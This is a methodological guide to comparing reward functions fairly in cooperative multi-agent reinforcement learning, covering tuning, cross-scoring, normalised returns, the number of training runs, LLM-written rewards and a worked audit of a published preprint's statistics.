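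Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025), in *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias*, compare rewards by win rate on a small StarCraft map with three marines. Teams trained on a reward for damage dealt, which gave no credit for staying alive, won about half their battles, and adding the reward for winning didn't help. A reward only for winning was too sparse to learn from. Yang and colleagues' own method trains a separate policy on each reward, shares experience between the policies, and trains a controller only on wins to choose among them. Teams trained this way won nearly every battle, so a designer may not have to settle on a single reward, although the evidence comes from one map.

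*Debate2Create* (2026), a system in which language models design both a robot's body and its reward function, uses a different common scale. It scores each single-robot design by the robot's distance from its starting point, summed over all steps, because, according to the paper, comparing returns would mix task performance with choices about the reward. The distance score had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the standard return, so the two generally agreed but could easily rank a particular pair of designs differently.

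### Giving each reward function the same chance

Each reward function should get the same number of environment steps, the same number of tuning runs and the same range of settings to try, but the final settings can differ. A learning rate that suits rewards between 0 and 1 may be useless for rewards between −500 and 0, so a fixed rate can favour the reward function it was tuned on. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately, with three seeds per combination of settings, and the same practice works for reward functions. The researcher should choose the settings by the task metric and then train new teams for the final result.

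The teams should differ only in the reward and its tuned settings. *Debate2Create* shows how a second change can obscure the reward's effect. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the new reward raised the score from 4,183 to 5,383 with the old body and from 3,677 to 6,257 with the redesigned one. Anyone comparing only 4,183 with 6,257 would attribute a gain of 2,074 to the reward, but the reward added 1,200 on the old body and 2,580 on the new one.

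For the same reason, taking a competing method's result from an earlier publication is risky. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) examined 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning. Papers reported very different results for the QMIX algorithm on the same StarCraft map. Some of the gap came from different game versions and training times, but results still differed when these matched. Agents therefore need to be trained afresh with each reward function, using the same code.

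Which reward function works better can depend on the learning algorithm, so the comparison should include at least two algorithms that learn in different ways. Yang and colleagues used QMIX and MAPPO, and the damage reward failed with both. If reward function A works better with one algorithm and B with the other, averaging the results would hide the most useful finding, so each algorithm needs its own row in the table.

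The choice of tasks can also change the result. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed published data in which QMIX beat a simpler algorithm, VDN, over 14 StarCraft maps. When they kept only six of the maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), the difference disappeared and VDN seemed to learn faster. Six maps was a reasonable number by the field's standards, so a researcher could get either result without doing anything unusual. They also found that by 2021 the best win rates on most popular maps were at or near 100%. On such a map, win rate can't distinguish between two reward functions that both train teams to win every battle.

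### Cross-scoring the trained teams

After training, the researcher scores every team under every reward function and every task metric. This takes little extra work, because the researcher can compute all the scores from the same evaluation episodes.

The numbers in the table below are invented. Three teams have 25 steps to cover three landmarks, and each has trained on a different reward. The landmark-distance and agent-distance rewards are the negative landmark sum and agent sum compared earlier. The coverage reward is 1 per step for each covered landmark. Returns are undiscounted and averaged over training runs.

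| Team trained on | Return, landmark distance | Return, agent distance | Return, coverage | Success rate | Steps to finish (failures count as 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark distance | **−15** | −13 | 36 | **70%** | **17.3** |
| Agent distance | −24 | **−9** | 32 | 15% | 22.9 |
| Coverage | −19 | −11 | **40** | 45% | 18.7 |

Only numbers in the same column are comparable. Under each reward function, the team trained on it gets the highest return, so each of the three designers could publish a table in which their reward function comes first. The team trained on the landmark-distance reward does best on the task metrics. A reader who saw only each team's return on its own reward (−15, −9 and 40) would pick the coverage reward, whose team fails more often than it succeeds.

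The last column would also mislead if it left out failures. Suppose the coverage team finishes its successful episodes in 11 steps and the landmark-distance team in 14. The coverage team would seem faster only because its slow episodes tend to end as failures and drop out of the average. With failures counted as 25 steps, the coverage team averages 0.45 × 11 + 0.55 × 25 = 18.7 steps and the landmark-distance team averages 17.3.

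The table also helps diagnose the rewards. The three teams rank in the same order by landmark distance as by success rate, and in the opposite order by agent distance. Before publishing the success rates, the researcher should still watch some of the episodes used to calculate them for signs of reward hacking.

### Why normalised returns aren't enough

Researchers often rescale returns so that they can average over tasks. A common formula, known from the D4RL benchmark, is

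100 × (team's return − random team's return) / (expert team's return − random team's return).

A normalized score assigns 0 to a random team's return and 100 to an expert team's. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (Martinez, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to compare learning methods on Simple Spread and two other tasks whose raw returns have different ranges. Without normalization, the task with the largest returns would dominate the average. Scores can exceed 100 because a team can outperform the expert team, and the paper's method reaches 105.81 on one task.

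The formula does not make two reward functions comparable. Suppose a random team in the invented example has a return of −47 under both distance rewards, and an expert team has −12 under both. On their own rewards, the landmark-distance team scores 100 × 32/35 = 91 and the agent-distance team scores 100 × 38/35 = 109. The agent-distance team, which succeeds 15% of the time, therefore seems better than the expert, while the landmark-distance team, which succeeds 70% of the time, seems worse. The normalised score measures how far a team has moved from random to expert on a given reward, so if that reward doesn't account for abandoned landmarks, the score doesn't either.

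Papoudakis and colleagues use a variant that gives the worst algorithm on each task 0 and the best 1, so an algorithm's score also depends on which others are in the comparison. In their results for Simple Spread, MAPPO's return was −133.54, the best was −126.62 and the worst, from the algorithm COMA, was −204.31. These returns give MAPPO a normalised score of 0.91. Without COMA, the worst return would be −141.70 and MAPPO's score would drop to 0.54, although its agents would behave as before.

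Normalising a *task metric* across tasks is fine, provided that every reward function uses the same metric and the same reference teams.

### Unfamiliar partners and other team sizes

Agents that train together can develop behaviors that work only with one another. Urgun and Gungor note that this problem is well documented in research on zero-shot coordination, which tests agents with partners they did not train with.

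Suppose two robots have to pass each other in a corridor, and a researcher trains ten pairs with each of two reward functions. Under reward function A, every pair learns to pass without a collision, but five pairs keep left and five keep right. Reward function B gives a slightly higher reward for keeping right, so all ten pairs keep right. The success rate is 100% under both reward functions when robots meet their training partners. If the researcher swaps partners between runs, there are 10 × 9 = 90 new pairings for each reward function. Only 40 of A's pairings combine two robots with the same habit, so the success rate falls to 44% under A but stays at 100% under B.

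Both sets of agents should also be paired with the same outside partners, such as hand-coded agents or agents trained on a third reward function. Partners trained on A would give A's agents an advantage, because those agents are already adapted to how such partners behave. The 90 pairings reuse the same ten training runs, so a confidence interval has to treat the runs, not the pairings, as the independent samples.

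Changing the team size can test either the trained agents or the reward function, depending on whether the researcher retrains the agents. An agent in Simple Spread observes the position of every other agent and landmark, so an ordinary network trained with three agents can't accept the longer input it would get with six. The researcher then has to train new agents, and the result shows whether the reward function still works in a larger team. A designer who plans to reuse the reward function needs this test, but one who plans to deploy a single trained team, and may lose or add a robot later, needs to test those same agents at the new team size.

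Full coverage also gets harder as the number of landmarks grows. If each landmark has an independent 90% chance of being covered, a team covers every landmark 73% of the time when there are three and 53% of the time when there are six. The average fraction of landmarks covered is 90% in both cases, so it is the better metric for comparing team sizes.

### How many training runs

Suppose reward function A trains teams with an average success rate of 0.80 and B trains teams with an average of 0.70. Each average comes from ten training runs, and success rates differ between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of the difference is

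0.15 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 0.067.

With two groups of ten, a 95% interval extends 2.10 standard errors, or 0.14, to each side of the observed difference. The interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.24, so the data are consistent with a large advantage for A, no difference, or a slight advantage for B.

| Training runs per reward function | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.22 |
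| 10 | 0.14 |
| 18 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.08 |

With about 18 runs per reward function, the interval's half-width falls to 0.10, which is barely enough to exclude 0 when the observed difference is 0.10. If the true difference is 0.10, roughly half of such experiments would still give an interval that includes 0. Raising the chance of excluding 0 to 80% takes about 36 runs per reward function.

Testing on more episodes wouldn't solve this. Ten runs with 100 episodes each give 1,000 episodes per reward function. Treating them all as independent would give an interval from 0.06 to 0.14, which looks conclusive but applies only to these 20 trained teams, because it ignores how results vary between training runs. With 100 episodes per run, chance in the episodes accounts for less than a tenth of the variance between runs, so adding episodes would hardly narrow the correct interval.

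A designer who will train only once and deploy the result may care more about a single run. If success rates are roughly normally distributed with the averages above, a new run on A beats a new run on B about 68% of the time. Gorsane and colleagues recommend reporting this probability of improvement alongside confidence intervals. They recommend calculating the intervals with the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random draws from the original runs, with repeats allowed, to see how much it varies. A third of the papers they examined reported no measure of uncertainty.

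They also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. This keeps a few outlying runs from distorting a comparison of algorithms. In a comparison of reward functions, however, it can hide failed runs that a designer needs to know about. Suppose eight of ten teams trained with reward function A succeed 90% of the time and two never succeed, while all ten trained with reward function B succeed 80% of the time. The interquartile means are 0.90 for A and 0.80 for B, but the ordinary means are 0.72 and 0.80. The best solution is to plot every run and report both means.

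Martinez and colleagues trained each method 30 times and reported results for the final teams rather than from the best point in training. Their smallest lead was on the Adversary task, where their method scored 105.81 and the best rival scored 105.48, with standard deviations of 0.76 and 0.94. Ignoring the matching of seeds, the 95% interval for this difference runs from about −0.1 to 0.8, so it is unclear whether their method is better on this task. Their lead of 10.67 points on the Tag task is much more convincing, with an interval from about 6 to 15.

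The sign ± also needs an explanation wherever it appears. Papoudakis and colleagues use it for a 95% interval over five seeds, Martinez and colleagues for the standard deviation over 30 seeds, and Urgun and Gungor for the standard deviation over evaluation episodes. The deviation over episodes doesn't show whether another training run would do as well. If researchers publish the task metrics of every run, readers can calculate the interval or standard deviation they need. Gorsane and colleagues could check the StarCraft results only because the original researchers had released their data.

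### Rewards that language models write for teams

Systems that use language models to write reward functions have to compare them repeatedly. Urgun and Gungor's system writes four candidates in each of two rounds, trains a team briefly on each candidate, and selects among them using the game's own sparse reward. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, the selected reward function raised the sparse-reward return from 13 to 153.

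The paper reports deliveries as well as returns, which lets readers catch an error. Each delivery is worth 20 points, so a return of 153 fits the reported 7.65 deliveries. But the baseline's 0.15 deliveries would be worth only 3 points, and its reported return is 13. The paper calls the improvement nearly twelvefold, which fits the returns, whereas going from 0.15 to 7.65 deliveries would be a 51-fold improvement. The baseline was probably 0.65 deliveries, misprinted as 0.15.

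In *GARDEN*, Urgun (2026) tests whether a reward function still works in settings that its designer never saw. A language model investigates three development scenarios and writes six candidate reward programs, and it can test drafts in full training runs. A fixed formula is then used to select one program. It divides the improvement in task return over the environment's default reward by the default's return, then averages the results across scenarios. (For win rates, where the default's return is below 1, it uses the difference without dividing.) New teams then train from scratch on the chosen program, unchanged, in other scenarios, some with twice as many agents.

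With *GARDEN*, task returns in two unseen Overcooked kitchens were 58.2% and 52.5% higher than with the default reward. In two unseen combat scenarios, the average win rate rose from 51.0% to 89.9%. Two simpler ways of giving feedback to the language model reached 84.2% and 79.2% with the same number of candidates and trial runs, so most of the gain in combat doesn't depend on *GARDEN*'s main new feature, the freedom to investigate.

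The selection formula's weakness is that it averages relative improvements, which gives the most weight to scenarios in which the default reward does badly. For example, a program that raises the return from 10 to 40 in one kitchen and lowers it from 200 to 120 in another has changes of +300% and −40%. The average is +130%, although the two teams together deliver fewer dishes.

Urgun selects the program with a single training seed, so chance alone can also inflate the winner's score. If six reward functions are equally good and success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15, the best score from one run of each will on average be 0.19 above that function's true success rate. *GARDEN* avoids reporting this inflated score by training new teams in new scenarios, and *Debate2Create* avoids it by training its winning design five more times before reporting a result.

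The default reward in Overcooked might also have been a stronger baseline with its standard schedule, which gradually removes its bonuses during training. Urgun kept the bonuses constant under both rewards. The comparison doesn't show that a language model designs better rewards than a person would, since nobody redesigned the default reward with the same number of trial runs.

### Auditing a published comparison

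*On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (Aditya Akella, 2025 preprint) compares three methods on Simple Spread. MAPPO uses information about all the agents during training, while IPPO agents learn independently. In Akella's own method, DMARL-RSA, each agent learns an additional reward. Akella ran each method with three seeds and 5,000 episodes of 25 steps.

| Method | Final reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
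|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.92 ± 0.87 | 0.273 ± 0.008 |
| DMARL-RSA | −24.20 ± 0.09 | 0.888 ± 0.029 |
| IPPO | −23.19 ± 0.96 | 0.960 ± 0.045 |

MAPPO has by far the highest reward but covers the fewest landmarks. Akella calls this a coordination paradox. In his reading, the independent agents greedily chase the nearest landmarks, while MAPPO's agents learn complementary positions that reduce the total distance. He concludes that tasks that need close coordination need centralised training.

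This reading is possible, since three agents that hover just outside the landmarks can have a smaller total distance than a team that covers two landmarks and abandons the third, as in the near-miss example from the first section. But the reported rewards can't show that this happened. The environment reward in the preprint is minus a sum of distances, minus penalties for collisions, so it can never be above 0, and the figure of 1.92 must include bonuses.

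The preprint describes two bonuses, 0.5 for each covered landmark and an unspecified amount for being close to landmarks. The estimate below assumes that coverage is averaged over the 25 steps, that "covered" means within 0.1, and that the final reward is the total for an episode. MAPPO's coverage bonus is then 0.5 × 0.273 × 25 = 3.4. Its distance penalty is at least 0.1 × 2.727 × 25 = 6.8, because every uncovered landmark is at least 0.1 from the nearest agent. A final reward of 1.92 therefore requires at least 5.3 from the proximity bonus. If that bonus pays every agent for being near *any* landmark, three agents crowded around one landmark could all collect it. This is a guess, but it would explain the high reward and poor coverage without assuming a sophisticated strategy.

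None of the methods does the task well, since none covers even one landmark on average. A team placed at random would cover about 0.07 landmarks, so all three are better than chance. They may need more training. Papoudakis and colleagues trained MAPPO and IPPO on Simple Spread for 20 million steps, 160 times as long, and got nearly identical returns of −133.54 and −133.86. The reward scales differ, so these returns can't be compared with Akella's, but they give no sign of a large advantage for centralised training on this task.

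The statistics contain errors too. Akella reports effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. For MAPPO and DMARL-RSA, the printed figures give

d = 26.12 / √((0.87² + 0.09²)/2) = 42.

| Comparison | Printed effect size | Effect size from the printed means and deviations |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO and DMARL-RSA | 2.84 | 42 |
| MAPPO and IPPO | 2.76 | 27 |
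| DMARL-RSA and IPPO | 0.12 | 1.5 |

An effect size of 2.84 would require a standard deviation of about 9, so the printed values may come from individual episodes or from an earlier stage of training. The text also reports 7.5% better coverage for DMARL-RSA than for IPPO, but 0.888 is 7.5% lower than 0.960. It describes DMARL-RSA's reward as a 1.01-point improvement, although −24.20 is worse than −23.19.

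The methods also had different settings. The text gives one learning rate for all three, but the appendix lists a higher rate for MAPPO and four passes over each batch of data instead of three. A more serious problem is that MAPPO's returns at the start of training ranged from about −20 to +19 across seeds. At least one barely trained team scored far above the final average of 1.92, so it is hard to treat this reward as a measure of skill.

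The data support a much narrower conclusion than Akella's. After a short training period, MAPPO scored higher on a reward that includes bonuses, while the two decentralised methods covered more than three times as many landmarks. IPPO's advantage over DMARL-RSA is too small to be certain with three seeds, so there is no evidence that the learned rewards helped. If the nine trained teams still exist, rescoring them on plain distance, collisions and coverage would show whether MAPPO's agents took up better positions, without any new training.
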